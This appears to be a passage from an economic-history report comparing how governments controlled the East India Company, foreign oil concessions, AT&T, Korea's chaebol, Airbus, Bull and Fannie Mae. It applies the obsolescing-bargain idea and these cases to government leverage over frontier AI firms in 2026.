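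The company accepted a gentler law from the next prime minister, William Pitt. Under his India Act of 1784, a Board of Control made up of ministers could read and rewrite the directors' orders on war, taxes and government. The company kept its trade, its shareholders and its right to appoint staff. The modern term "soft nationalisation" describes this arrangement well.

After that, the charter's expiry date gave Parliament leverage. The company had to renew the charter every 20 years, and it lost some of its privileges each time. In 1813 it lost its monopoly of trade with India. In 1833 it lost its monopoly of trade with China and had to stop trading, though its shareholders got a guaranteed dividend of 10.5 per cent, paid out of Indian taxes. By the time much of its Bengal army rebelled in 1857, it was in effect a contractor that ran an empire for the state. Parliament ended its rule the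 following year.

British ministers took eight years after 1765 to start regulating the East India Company's rule in Bengal, 19 years to gain control of its main decisions, and 93 years to end its rule. Indians paid for the company's wars, its dividends and its shareholders' compensation, and after 1858 the British government ruled them from London instead.

### Oil under someone else's ground

In 1901 the shah of Persia, now Iran, sold a British investor, William Knox D'Arcy, the right to look for oil in most of the country for 60 years. D'Arcy promised £20,000 in cash, the same amount in shares and 16 per cent of the profits. The price was reasonable at the time, because nobody knew whether there was any oil. He nearly ran out of money before his drillers found oil in 1908.

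Early concessions gave foreign companies exclusive rights over land, and Yew and colleagues point out that a state's authority has traditionally been strongest over land. In 1914 Britain bought a majority of the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, which had taken over D'Arcy's concession in Iran, mainly to secure fuel for its navy. Iranian ministers who argued with the company were then also arguing with the British government.

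The terms soon looked unfair to Iranians. A new agreement in 1933 did not settle the matter, and from 1940 British revenue from Iranian oil grew much faster than Iran's. *Why do leaders nationalize the oil industry?* (Mahdavi, 2014) describes how the opposition politician Hossein Makki compared Iran's terms with those of its competitors. The company offered Iran seven shillings a ton in 1949, while Iraq was negotiating for 18 and Venezuela was getting about 30.

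Saudi Arabia began with a similar concession in 1933 but dealt with a more flexible company. Aramco, owned by American oil firms, could produce a barrel of oil there for 23 cents, compared with $1.01 in the United States, so it had a lot to lose. In 1948 Saudi officials asked whether it could pay them the income tax it was paying to Washington. On 30 December 1950 it agreed to share its profits equally with the king. US tax law let the company subtract much of what it paid him from its US tax bill, so American taxpayers bore much of the cost.

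Britain refused to offer Iran an equal split of oil profits. On 20 March 1951, less than two weeks after an assassin killed a prime minister who opposed nationalisation, Iran's parliament voted to take over the oil industry. The Royal Navy then enforced an embargo on Iranian oil. After two years of failed negotiations, American and British intelligence agencies overthrew the new prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh. In 1954 a group of American, British and French companies took over running the oilfields together with Iran's national company.

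Mahdavi calculates that Iran received 27 per cent of the revenue from its oil between 1943 and 1951, while Saudi Arabia received 62 per cent. He concludes that Aramco's willingness to renegotiate delayed its loss of the fields until 1974. Two countries are a small sample, and their governments differed in many other ways. But Aramco's owners seem to have taken the same view. In 1951 the president of one of them, Standard Oil of New Jersey, told shareholders that sharing revenue fairly protected against nationalisation.

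It did not protect them forever. Iraq took over its main oil company in 1972, Iran took full control in 1973, and Saudi Arabia bought out Aramco in stages between 1974 and 1980. Takeovers had become less risky, though the legal right to carry them out was no stronger than in 1951. FREE Policy Briefs' *Investing, Producing and Paying Taxes Under Weak Property Rights* attributes the change to the decline of British and American military power in the late 1960s. After Vietnam, governments thought it much less dangerous to defy the United States than it had been for Mossadegh. Each successful takeover also made the next one safer, because the companies' home countries could not boycott every producer's oil.

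### The obsolescing bargain in numbers

Raymond Vernon, a Harvard economist, developed the idea of the obsolescing bargain in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) to explain why deals like these tend to break down. The host country gains leverage once the company has built something it can't take home.

Suppose a plant costs 100 to build, lasts ten years, earns 40 a year and costs 10 a year to run. Ignoring interest, it brings in 30 a year after running costs, or 300 over its life. The company needs 100 of that to recover the construction cost, which leaves 200. So before construction, the host can demand at most 20 a year, because nobody will build the plant if it asks for more.

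Once the plant exists, the company has spent the 100 whether it stays or leaves. It is better off staying as long as it earns more than its running costs, so the host can now take up to 30 a year. Over ten years, the extra 10 a year adds up to 100, the cost of the plant. A company that expects this won't build, even if the host sincerely promises to take only 20. The host then gets nothing, so a government may be worse off if it can't make a believable promise.

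Oil companies responded by delaying investment and production. The FREE brief summarises a study by Paltseva, Toews and Troya-Martinez of 3,494 oil and gas sites owned by seven large companies. Where governments faced few legal limits, the companies' investment, production and tax payments ran about two years later than elsewhere. The difference appeared only after 1968, when takeovers became a realistic danger. By delaying, a company ensured that the government could always expect further benefits from it. Paltseva, Toews and Troya-Martinez estimate that this cost the average host country about $120 million a year.

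Vernon's theory fits oil and copper better than it fits most other industries. Even between 1960 and 1976, when takeovers were most common, governments in developing countries expropriated fewer than 5 per cent of the foreign-owned firms there. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) reviews several cases that contradict the theory. Mexico's government had the most leverage over foreign car makers before they entered the country, when they wanted access to its customers. The companies became stronger once they had local suppliers and dealers who depended on them.

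A company can also increase what a government would lose by taking it over. When Chile nationalised its copper mines in 1971, the American firm Kennecott received nearly full compensation because it had built alliances inside Chile and abroad. Anaconda had no such allies in Chile and got nothing. According to Eden and colleagues, a company that keeps bringing in new technology is safer still, because a government that seizes it loses future improvements.

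### When governments take the oil

Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011), in *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, tested when governments nationalise oil producers. An earlier version, which they summarised for VoxEU, covered 73 nationalisations of foreign-owned oil producers worldwide from 1960 to 2002. The published article extends the period to 2006.

For each country and year, the study recorded whether the government had seized an oil company, how far the oil price was above or below its long-run trend, and how strong the country's political institutions were. It measured institutions both by the legal and political limits on the ruler and by the level of democracy. Governments were more likely to nationalise oil companies when the price was high relative to its trend and when institutions were weak. The result about institutions also held within individual countries, so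 it does not just reflect permanent differences between, say, Norway and Libya.

A government that seizes oil companies when prices rise could get the same money by taxing them more, and it would keep their engineers. Economists' explanation is that nobody can enforce such a tax deal, because the government is both a party to the contract and the authority that would have to uphold it. The government keeps its word only while it expects to gain more from future cooperation than from seizing the oil today. When the price is very high, seizing the oil can be worth more than all the expected benefits of continued cooperation.

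Mahdavi reached similar conclusions with a different measure. He studied 62 oil-producing countries from 1945 to 2005 and counted a nationalisation when a state set up its own majority-owned oil company. An unusually large rise in the oil price increased the estimated chance of nationalisation in a given year from about 1 per cent to 4 per cent. He also found that governments were more likely to nationalise in the year after others had.

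His model does not fit every case. Iran nationalised in 1951, when prices were low and its parliament limited the ruler's power, so anger about unfair terms probably mattered more there than the price. The model also put the chance of an American nationalisation at 10 per cent in 1974, but the United States never nationalised. Even under the conditions that make takeovers more common, most governments leave the companies alone in most years.

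### AT&T and the long settlement

AT&T was a private American company, so Washington could deal with it without worrying about a foreign navy. The company had built its business on Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patents. After they expired in the 1890s, thousands of small telephone companies appeared. AT&T bought many of them and refused to connect others to its long-distance lines. In 1909 it also bought control of Western Union, the main telegraph company.

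The Justice Department threatened AT&T with an antitrust case. In December 1913 Nathan Kingsbury, a vice president of AT&T, promised the attorney general in a letter that the company would sell its Western Union shares, connect independent telephone companies to its long-distance network, and stop buying competitors without approval. In return the government left the rest of AT&T intact. Over time this became a wider bargain, in which regulators set AT&T's prices and protected it from competition, and AT&T extended telephone service to most of the country.

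The federal government took control of the telephone network on 1 August 1918, during the First World War, and gave it back a year later. AT&T suffered very little. Its managers went on running the network under the postmaster general, and the government guaranteed its dividends. Officials also raised long-distance prices by about a fifth and introduced a charge for connecting new customers, which would have been harder for the company to do by itself. The public complained about the prices, and Congress soon lost interest in keeping the network.

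By the middle of the twentieth century, AT&T had more than the telephone monopoly it had asked for. Its subsidiary Western Electric made nearly all of AT&T's equipment, and its research arm, Bell Labs, invented the transistor in 1947. In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T. But AT&T was also a military supplier that ran a nuclear weapons laboratory for the government, and the Defense Department asked the Justice Department to be lenient.

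The case ended in 1956 with a consent decree, a court-enforced settlement. AT&T kept Western Electric but had to stay out of most businesses other than telephones and government work. It also had to license its existing patents, nearly 8,000 of them, to other American companies, almost always for free. The economist Martin Watzinger and colleagues estimated in 2020 that this increased later inventions building on those patents by 17 per cent. The gain came largely from small, young companies in other industries. The economists found no gain in telephone equipment, where AT&T was still the main buyer.

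Microwave radio eventually made the monopoly harder to defend, because it let companies such as MCI carry long-distance calls without stringing wires across the country. These companies still needed AT&T's local lines to reach customers. The Justice Department sued AT&T again in November 1974. In 1981 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger wanted the department to drop the case because the armed forces relied on the network, but this time its antitrust chief, William Baxter, refused. AT&T settled in January 1982, and on 1 January 1984 it gave up its local telephone companies, which held about three-quarters of its assets.

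The break-up came 70 years after Kingsbury's letter and more than nine years after the second lawsuit began. During both lawsuits, one government department wanted to weaken AT&T while another depended on it. The new settlement also gave AT&T something it wanted in 1984, the freedom to sell computers. The separation was not permanent, since one of the local companies AT&T had given up bought it in 2005 and took its name.

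### When the asset goes stale

AT&T's copper wires stayed useful for decades, whereas an AI model can lose its lead within months. Anthropic released Mythos 5 two months after Mythos Preview, so a government that had seized the earlier model would soon have needed researchers to build a new one.

The firm's other assets last longer. Its chips stay useful for several years, and a data centre's building and power lines can last for decades. An adaptation of Vernon's example shows why the difference in lifespan matters. Each asset below earns 40 a year and costs 10 a year to run. The first column of totals shows the most a host could take over ten years while leaving the owner enough to cover its costs. The second shows the total if the host takes everything above running costs from the start and the owner never invests again.

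| Asset | Host keeps its promise | Host takes everything |
|---|---|---|
| Plant costing 100 that lasts ten years | 200 | 300 |
| Data centre costing 100, of which 60 is for chips that the owner must replace after five years | 140 | 150 |
| Model that costs 10 and that the owner must replace every year | 200 | 30 |

Breaking the promise gains the host an extra 100 with the ordinary plant but leaves it 170 worse off with the model, because the host then gets 30 in the first year and nothing after that. With the data centre, the host gains only 10, and other companies might then refuse to build there. But it would still have a building with a power connection, which it could offer to another firm.

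These invented numbers depend heavily on how long chips last. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) estimates that buying and running new chips in 2026 costs 3.2 times as much, for the same amount of data moved through memory, as running older Nvidia H100s that are already paid for. An owner facing that gap would keep using old chips for longer, which would give the host more time to raise its demands. Scarce electricity has the opposite effect, because at some point a newer chip earns so much more from the same power that the owner has to replace the old one.

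Debt can also tie an owner to a site. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) warns that a data centre's loans may outlast the useful life of its chips, a problem telephone companies had after laying too much fibre-optic cable around 2000. An owner with five years of payments left can't easily abandon a building when the county raises taxes.

So a frontier AI firm has two different bargains. Its bargain with the place that hosts its computers is a little like the one Vernon described. American towns and states often weaken their position at the start, when secretive competitions for data centres rush officials into tax breaks, according to Brookings' *Turning the data center boom into long-term local prosperity*. They have more room to bargain later. For example, many states exempt data centre equipment from sales tax. Ending the exemption would cost the owner nothing on the machines it already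 has, but would make every replacement more expensive.

Local governments have also become less eager to have data centres built. In April 2026 Maine's House of Representatives voted to block large new data centres until November 2027 (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Big Tech's Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling*, 2026). Morgan Stanley expects no similar federal ban and sees the combined effect of local decisions as the main limit on building (quoted in Fortune, 2026). A ban on new sites makes existing ones harder to replace, which gives the places that already have data centres more leverage over their owners.

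The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that the countries which host data centres will shape who controls AI, but this seems too strong for most hosts. A country that seized a data centre could stop the work done there, but it would not get the researchers, and a firm with spare computers elsewhere could move its models within hours. The host would have far more power if the firm had nowhere else to go, and at present the United States is the main country with that advantage. The Carnegie Endowment notes that all the major publicly reported AI data centres in Europe together appear to have less computing power than one site that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana.

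The other bargain is with the government of the firm's home country, where its researchers live. Vernon noticed late in his career that rich countries were also starting to ask more of companies already on their territory. *The realist adjusts the sails* (Eden, 2000) summarises the attitude Vernon described as "What have you done for me lately?" An AI firm can meet this demand by releasing a better model every few months, much as Bell Labs kept the Defense Department on AT&T's side. But better models don't protect the firm from a government that only wants to block a release.

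The oil studies also suggest that a takeover is most tempting when current income is high compared with what the government expects from later cooperation, since that is when governments seized oil. Anthropic and OpenAI are now in the opposite position, because both are losing money and nearly all their value lies in the future. A government that took over Anthropic in December 2026 would also inherit its contracts to buy computing capacity. A takeover would be much more tempting if the firms became very profitable and their models were no longer improving quickly, because the state would then have plenty of money to take and would lose much less if the best researchers left.

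## History: Korea's conglomerates, European champions and the American mortgage lenders

The governments of Britain and the oil states spent decades trying to control companies that were already powerful. South Korea tried to keep control from the start by owning the banks that lent to its companies. European governments funded an aircraft maker and a computer maker to compete with American firms, and the United States gave two mortgage companies advantages that ordinary lenders lacked.

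### Loans for exporters

When General Park Chung-hee seized power in 1961, South Korea was one of the poorest countries in Asia. His government took over the commercial banks, and the state controlled them for about two decades, according to *Engineering Economy* (2026). It kept interest rates on favoured loans below the market rate. Nearly every company wanted such a loan, so officials could largely decide which companies grew.

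In the 1960s they favoured exporters. A company with a foreign order could borrow cheaply to fill it, whether it made wigs or plywood. The government set export targets, and Park reviewed progress at monthly meetings with officials and business leaders. A company that fell short risked losing its cheap credit.

Exports were a good test because foreign customers did not care what the Korean government wanted. A department store in Chicago would buy a company's shirts only if they were cheap and well made, even if the company was in favor with ministers in Seoul. The test was imperfect because high tariffs on consumer goods let companies charge more at home and accept low prices abroad.

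*From catch-up to frontier* (2024) points out that the government also supported several firms in the same market and kept them competing. Officials could therefore compare shipbuilders and turn to another if one disappointed them. The chaebol, large family-owned business groups, benefited most. The OECD (2018) notes that the state relied on a few of their leaders, such as Chung Ju-yung of Hyundai and Lee Byung-chul of Samsung.

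### The heavy-industry drive of 1973

In January 1973 Park began to favour steel, other metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals, mainly for military reasons. President Nixon had said in 1969 that America's Asian allies should do more to defend themselves, and South Korea had no arms industry, while North Korea had been building one for years.

Foreign lenders had doubted that Korea could run such industries. In 1969 the World Bank helped block a steel mill, concluding that Korea "had no comparative advantage in the production of steel". *Manufacturing Revolutions* (Lane, 2025), which quotes this verdict, reports that the government supported the drive with "policy loans". These made up half of all domestic credit, and their average interest rate was five percentage points lower than that of ordinary loans. Favoured industries also got tax breaks and could import machinery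 with little or no duty.

The drive's effects are hard to isolate because Korea was growing fast anyway. Lane used manufacturing data from 1967 to 1986 to compare industries that the government targeted with those it did not. The more detailed of his two datasets covers 278 industries, of which 102 were targeted. For each year, he measured how much the gap between the two groups differed from the gap in 1972.

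Suppose steel and shirts both start at 100 in 1972, and ten years later shirts have reached 200 and steel 450. Lane would attribute the extra 250 to the drive, on the assumption that steel would otherwise have reached 200 too. This is reasonable only if the two groups of industries would have grown at a similar pace without the drive, so Lane checked how they were growing before 1973. He also compared Korean industries with the same industries abroad, in case heavy industry was booming everywhere.

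Relative to other industries, the targeted ones more than doubled their output, and their output per worker rose by over 15 per cent. They also became 10 percentage points more likely to gain a comparative advantage in exports, which roughly means that a product makes up a larger share of Korea's exports than of the world's. Companies that bought steel or chemicals from the targeted industries grew too, but the targeted industries' own suppliers gained little. Lane found no sign that the drive had reduced investment elsewhere.

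An assassin killed Park in 1979, and his successors soon dismantled the special incentives. The study found that the targeted industries kept their lead afterward. Some of the export gains appeared only in the 1980s, so an evaluation in 1979 would have missed them.

Lane's comparison may overstate the drive's effect, because officials copied much of their list from Japan and may have picked industries that were about to grow in Korea anyway, though the foreign lenders did not expect those industries to grow. He also does not measure what the drive cost. A government can nearly always make an industry larger by lending it enough money, so growth alone doesn't show that the money was well spent.

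Kim, Lee and Shin (2021), in *The Plant-Level View of an Industrial Policy*, are less positive. They also find that output grew faster in the targeted industries and regions, but that total factor productivity, which measures how much a factory produces from its labour, machinery and materials combined, did not. Money and workers went to the wrong plants, particularly among new ones. Output per worker could still have risen, because a worker with a bigger furnace makes more steel, but total factor productivity also counts the furnace as an input.

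In *The Long-Term Effects of Industrial Policy*, Choi and Levchenko (2021) try to compare the drive's costs with its benefits. Their model suggests that without the drive, South Koreans' welfare would have been 3 to 4 per cent lower, mainly because companies would have learned less from experience. They also find that the subsidies had lasting effects. A firm that received the average subsidy had 8.6 per cent higher yearly sales growth from 1982 to 2009 than a similar firm without one, according to NBER's *South Korea's Industrial Policy*. The drive helped to build industries that survived after it ended, but judging whether its benefits exceeded its costs requires a model of how the economy would have developed without it.

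It also made a few companies very large. Kim and colleagues found that big new plants took a growing share of the targeted industries. VoxDev reports that Korea's top three firms were on average 2.3 times as productive as others in their sectors in 1972, and 8.8 times in 2011. The government had wanted strong companies, but a company much more productive than its competitors is harder to replace.

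### How the government destroyed Kukje

In 1984 Kukje was South Korea's seventh-largest chaebol, with more than 38,000 employees and businesses ranging from shoes to steel. Its founder, Yang Jung-mo, had ignored a fundraising drive by the new military president, Chun Doo-hwan, according to The Korea Times (2009). Yang believed he had also offended Chun by arriving late at a presidential dinner because of a snowstorm and by failing to deliver votes in his home city of Busan.

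*Legal Change in Post-Authoritarian South Korea* (Kim, 2003) describes how the government broke up the Kukje group. In December 1984 the finance ministry stopped a form of short-term borrowing that Kukje relied on. Kukje then borrowed frantically from commercial banks to repay its debts. On 7 February 1985 Chun approved a plan to divide the group among other companies. The finance minister had telephoned the heads of those companies himself. Kukje's main lender, Korea First Bank, did not know about the plan and was still negotiating a rescue. On 21 February its staff learned from a press release, written by the ministry in the bank's name, that the bank was breaking up Kukje.

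The group really was in trouble. It owed 1.68 trillion won, nearly as much as its annual sales, and had gone from a small profit in 1983 to a loss of 30.7 billion won in 1984. But other chaebol also had enormous debts, and the government decided which of them could keep borrowing. It gave generous terms to the companies that bought Kukje's businesses. Hanil, which took the shoe business, had 100 billion won of debt forgiven and got 15 years to repay another 150 billion.

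Kukje's collapse also hurt innocent companies, because moneylenders became nervous about anyone who did business with the group. As a result, many of Busan's shoemakers could not raise cash for their daily operations (Los Angeles Times' *Kukje Collapse Hurts South Korea Port*).

In 1993, after South Korea had become a democracy, its Constitutional Court ruled that the finance minister had acted without legal authority. Yang still did not get most of his companies back. According to a note on the aftermath in the Constitutional Court of Korea's *Case on the Dissolution of Kukje Group* (1993), another court found the following year that the contracts selling his shares were valid even though the government's pressure had been unlawful. A legal right does little to restrain a government if a company can enforce it only after its rivals have divided its factories. Yang waited eight years for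 his ruling, whereas Anthropic got a court to suspend the Pentagon's measures in four weeks.

### When the groups became too large to fail

Hyundai's founder, Chung Ju-yung, handled Chun better than Yang did. According to Kirk in *Sons and Brothers*, he gave money to whoever was in power in return for favours. In 1992 he ran for president and won about 16 per cent of the vote. The government had restricted Hyundai's credit, and prosecutors charged Chung with diverting company money to his campaign. Hyundai survived, even though Chung's candidacy was a much more serious challenge to the government than Yang's small donation and late arrival at dinner.

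By then the state had sold its shares in most commercial banks, and elected politicians could no longer break up a company in secret. Kim argues that nothing replaced the state's old discipline over companies. Officials still influenced the banks, so companies bribed officials, politicians' relatives and bank directors to get loans. Korea First Bank, which had been unable to save Kukje, lent recklessly to the steelmaker Hanbo and the car maker Kia.

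Hanbo collapsed in January 1997 with debts of about $6 billion. Kia ran out of money that summer, and by the end of the year the 30 largest groups owed about five times as much as their shareholders had invested. Foreign banks refused to renew their loans, and in December South Korea had to accept a rescue of about $58 billion led by the International Monetary Fund. The chaebol's debts contributed to the crisis, as did Korean banks' short-term borrowing in dollars and a panic spreading across Asia from Thailand.

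In 1999 the Korean government let Daewoo, one of the largest chaebol, collapse, although lenders had assumed it would never let a leading chaebol fail. The lenders were only partly wrong, because the government also spent about 160 trillion won of public money over several years to repair the financial system. A government that lets a giant company fail may still have to rescue the banks that lent to it.

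### Airbus and Bull

In the 1960s the French government worried about depending on American computers. General Electric had taken control of Machines Bull, the main French computer maker, in 1964, and the US government had blocked the export of powerful computers for France's nuclear weapons programme. In 1966 the French government announced the Plan Calcul, which created a new national computer company and gave it public money and government orders. That company later merged with Bull, and the state nationalised the group in 1982.

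Bull never became a serious rival to IBM. It lost 6.8 billion francs in 1990 alone, and in 1994 the European Commission approved a capital injection of 11.1 billion francs. France then privatised the company but lent it another €450 million when it ran short of money in the early 2000s. The French technology firm Atos bought Bull in 2014 and later had financial trouble too.

On 31 March 2026 the French state bought Bull back for up to €404 million (Atos, 2026). Its offer in June 2025 had left out an AI unit that earned more than a third of the operating margin of the business it first considered buying (Atos, 2025). Bull has about 3,000 employees and yearly revenue of €720 million (AFP, 2026), so the state paid less than seven months' revenue.

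Bull was a commercial failure, but it still builds the supercomputers that France uses to develop nuclear weapons. Its factory in Angers is the only one of its kind in Europe, according to Data Centre Solutions' *French State completes acquisition of Bull*. If France mainly wanted a supplier that no foreign government could cut off, it got one. It might have spent less by funding only supercomputers and leaving office computers to other companies.

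Airbus also started badly. France and West Germany set it up in 1970, after the British government withdrew, and its first plane entered service in 1974. For a year and a half in the mid-1970s, Airbus sold almost nothing. In 1977 it lent four planes to the American airline Eastern for six months, and Eastern liked them enough to order 23. By 2003 Airbus was delivering more airliners than Boeing.

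Airbus and the French national computer company had similar political support, but Airbus had several advantages. Its first customers included state-owned airlines, but the European market was too small, so it had to build planes that airlines outside Europe wanted. It filled a gap in the market with a wide-body, twin-engine plane for medium distances, and it bought American engines instead of insisting on European ones. French ministries had to favour the computer company, so its sales to them were weak evidence of the quality of its machines.

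Airbus also had longer to recover its design costs, because manufacturers can sell a successful airliner for decades. Computers of the 1970s were out of date within a few years, so Bull had to catch up again with every new generation. Customers who had written their software for IBM's machines also could not easily switch to another company's.

Governments can fail in aviation too. Britain and France spent well over £1 billion on Concorde, which flew twice as fast as sound. Despite good engineering and generous government funding, it failed for lack of customers, and only the two countries' own national airlines put it into service. The same country could therefore back a success and a failure in one industry within ten years.

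### What Airbus cost

European governments lent Airbus part of the cost of each new model and were repaid from sales. If a plane sold badly, taxpayers lost much of the money. No private bank would have offered such terms, and the United States complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2004. After the WTO ruled in 2011, American officials put the unfair subsidies at $18 billion. In 2019 WTO arbitrators allowed Washington to impose tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods a year.

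Those tariffs fell on products such as French wine and Spanish olives, so people outside the aircraft industry bore part of the cost. Boeing had also received unlawful subsidies, and the WTO later let Europe retaliate with tariffs on about $4 billion of American goods.

Airlines everywhere benefited from having another large manufacturer to buy from. Economists who modelled Airbus in the 1980s and 1990s disagreed about whether Europe gained overall, because that depends on what Boeing would have charged without Airbus. The case for Airbus is strong if a government mainly wants a European aircraft industry, but weaker if it wants the best return on taxpayers' money.

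### The guarantee that the government denied giving

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from American banks, which can then use the money to lend again. Congress created Fannie Mae in 1938 as a government agency and turned it into a company with private shareholders in 1968. Congress founded Freddie Mac in 1970 to do similar work. Both had federal charters, paid no state or local income tax, and could borrow up to $2.25 billion from the Treasury with the Treasury's approval.

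The bonds of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac stated that the government did not guarantee them. Investors treated them as guaranteed anyway and accepted a lower interest rate, because they thought no president would let companies that financed so many American homes go bankrupt. Wayne Passmore, an economist at the Federal Reserve, estimated in 2005 that this lowered the two companies' borrowing rates by about 0.4 percentage points but homebuyers' mortgage rates by only about 0.07 points.

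An interest rate 0.4 percentage points lower saves $4 million a year on $1 billion of debt. A family with a $200,000 mortgage would save about $140. Much of the benefit went to shareholders, who had a reason to want the firms to borrow as much as possible, because they kept the profits if house prices rose and someone else would probably repay the lenders if prices crashed.

The companies spent more than $150 million on lobbying in the decade before 2008 to protect this arrangement. In 2005, after a Senate committee approved a bill to tighten regulation, Freddie Mac secretly paid a consulting firm $2 million to campaign against it, and the full Senate never voted on the bill. The following year Freddie Mac agreed to pay a $3.8 million fine for illegal political fundraising.

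Lobbying is only part of the explanation. Both parties wanted more Americans to own homes, and members of Congress could support that aim through Fannie Mae without voting for any public spending. The two companies' regulator was also easier to keep weak because its budget was small and Congress set it each year.

By 2008 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac owned or guaranteed more than $5 trillion of mortgages, about half of the American total, with very little capital to absorb losses. In July, as house prices fell, Congress gave the Treasury power to rescue them. On 7 September the government took control. It replaced both chief executives and received the right to buy 79.9 per cent of each company's ordinary shares for almost nothing. The shares lost nearly all their value, but the bondholders, who had counted on the government to guarantee the companies' debts, received every payment.

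The Treasury eventually put about $191 billion into Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and had received about $301 billion in dividends by 2019. Those figures don't account for the risk taxpayers took when nobody knew how far house prices would fall. The government still controlled both companies in 2025, having found it much harder to decide how to give them up than to take them over.

OpenAI briefly suggested a federal backstop, which would have been an open guarantee that Congress could at least have debated and charged for. Fannie Mae's guarantee arose because lenders expected government support, so officials could not end it by denying that it existed. Lenders to an AI firm could come to expect the same support if they thought the stock market depended on the firm.

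### Do political friends bring rescues?

These companies are famous partly because they got into dramatic trouble. *Political Connections and Corporate Bailouts* (Faccio, Masulis and McConnell, 2006) covers a much larger group. It pairs each of 450 listed companies in 35 countries that had political connections at the start of 1997 with a similar company that had none, usually from the same country and industry and with a similar market value.

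A company counted as connected if a top executive, or someone with at least 10 per cent of the votes, was a head of state, a minister or a member of parliament, or a close relative of a head of state or minister. Companies also counted if the business press or earlier research had identified a connection. A bailout was help, such as cash, a cheap loan or a loan guarantee, that a company in financial trouble got from its own government. The French loan to Bull is one of the study's examples.

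| | Companies | Bailed out, 1997–2002 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politically connected | 450 | 51 | 11.3% |
| Similar but unconnected | 450 | 20 | 4.4% |

Connected companies were about two and a half times as likely to get a bailout as unconnected ones. Malaysia accounted for 17 of the 51, but the result held when Faccio and colleagues left Malaysia out, and it became stronger when they left out banks. The connections existed before the bailouts, so companies had not formed them only once they were in trouble. Old connections predicted bailouts about as well as recent ones.

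Connected companies also did worse after a bailout. Two years later, their average return on assets was still about six percentage points below that of their peers, while bailed-out companies without connections had caught up with theirs. The connected companies' debts also kept growing. This suggests that governments rescued some companies that they would have let fail without those connections. In *Politics and Finance*, Akey, Gupta and Lewellen (2025) review later research and find that political ties also bring public contracts, cheaper debt and gentler enforcement.

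The study can't prove that connections caused the bailouts, because a company with a minister on its board may differ from others in ways the data don't show. Nearly two-thirds of the indirect connections came from earlier studies, which may over-represent the most notorious cases. The sample had only ten connected companies in the United States, one of which got a bailout. The study's definition of a connection would also miss much of the influence that frontier AI firms have. President Trump's accounts held millions of dollars of Nvidia stock, but that is far below the 10 per cent stake that would count as a connection.

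### Six cases and four conditions

The first row of the table below covers Britain's dealings with the East India Company, and the second covers host countries' dealings with foreign oil companies. "Withdrawing support" means something different in each case, such as refusing a loan, ending a monopoly or cancelling a concession.

| Case | Rival suppliers | Assets that cannot move | State able to judge the work | Credible threat to withdraw support |
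|---|---|---|---|---|
| East India Company | Few before 1813 | Land and forts | Hardly, since letters took six months | Yes, once it needed loans and new charters |
| Oil concessions | Few at first, more by the 1970s | Oilfields and wells | Poorly at first, better later | Weak until about 1970 |
| AT&T | Few until microwave radio | Wires and exchanges | Partly | Weak while the armed forces depended on it |
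| Korea's chaebol | Several in each industry | Factories | Yes, through export sales | Strong in 1985, weak by 1997 |
| Airbus and Bull | Both faced American rivals, but French ministries favoured Bull | Factories | Airbus: yes, through foreign orders. Bull: poorly | Airbus: some, since Britain had left. Bull: weak |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Mainly each other | American mortgages and federal charters | Poorly | None that lenders believed |
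| Frontier AI firms, December 2026 | Five in the United States, fewer for the best chips | Data centres, but not models or staff | Usefulness yes, safety poorly | Strong against one lab, weak against all |

The American government can choose among more rival suppliers than most of these governments could. That helps less when one lab has something the others lack, as Anthropic briefly did with Mythos.

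Korea's government could be fairly confident that a shipyard it had paid for would still be there and be useful ten years later, but nobody can expect the same of an AI lab's models or researchers.

Officials can learn something about AI models from what customers buy, much as Korean officials learned from exports. A company that pays for Claude instead of ChatGPT presumably finds it more useful. But customers cannot easily tell whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and they have little reason to pay to find out. Officials need their own tests for that, but the federal testing centre is small.

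A government can threaten to withdraw support from one firm more credibly than from a whole industry. Washington can punish a single lab, as Chun punished Kukje, though American courts make this much harder. A president could not as easily stop supporting all the labs and their suppliers at once, because so much of the stock market's value depends on them. In this respect the industry resembles the chaebol of the 1990s more than those of the 1970s.

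### How much six cases can show

Among the four conditions, the threat to withdraw support seems to matter most. The Korean state steered the chaebol while it could cut off their loans and lost much of its control when it no longer could. Parliament gained power over the East India Company when the company needed money, but nobody believed Washington would abandon Fannie Mae. Immovable assets explain very little of the difference between the cases, because every company in the table had them.

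This pattern could easily be a coincidence. Four present-or-absent conditions can combine in 16 ways, and six cases can cover at most six of them. If someone filled in the four columns by tossing a coin for each entry, there would be about a 12 per cent chance that at least one column matched the six outcomes perfectly or was their exact opposite. The real table leaves even more room for a match, because its entries include words such as "partly" and "weak", and anyone who fills it in already knows the outcomes.

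The choice of cases causes a bigger problem. Historians write much more about companies that conquered Bengal or nearly brought down the banking system than about the many firms that took a subsidy, did roughly what the government asked and never caused a crisis. A sample of famous struggles will therefore make such struggles seem more common than they are. The outcomes are also hard to compare, since Korea wanted factories, Iran wanted a fair share of its oil money and Congress wanted cheaper mortgages.

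Changes within one country are more informative than comparisons between countries, because more stays the same. Korea in 1985 and Korea in 1997 had many of the same companies, banks and officials, yet the government's power over the companies had fallen sharply. Even this comparison doesn't show whether that was because the chaebol had grown or because Korea had become a democracy, in which a president could no longer ruin a businessman for giving too little money.
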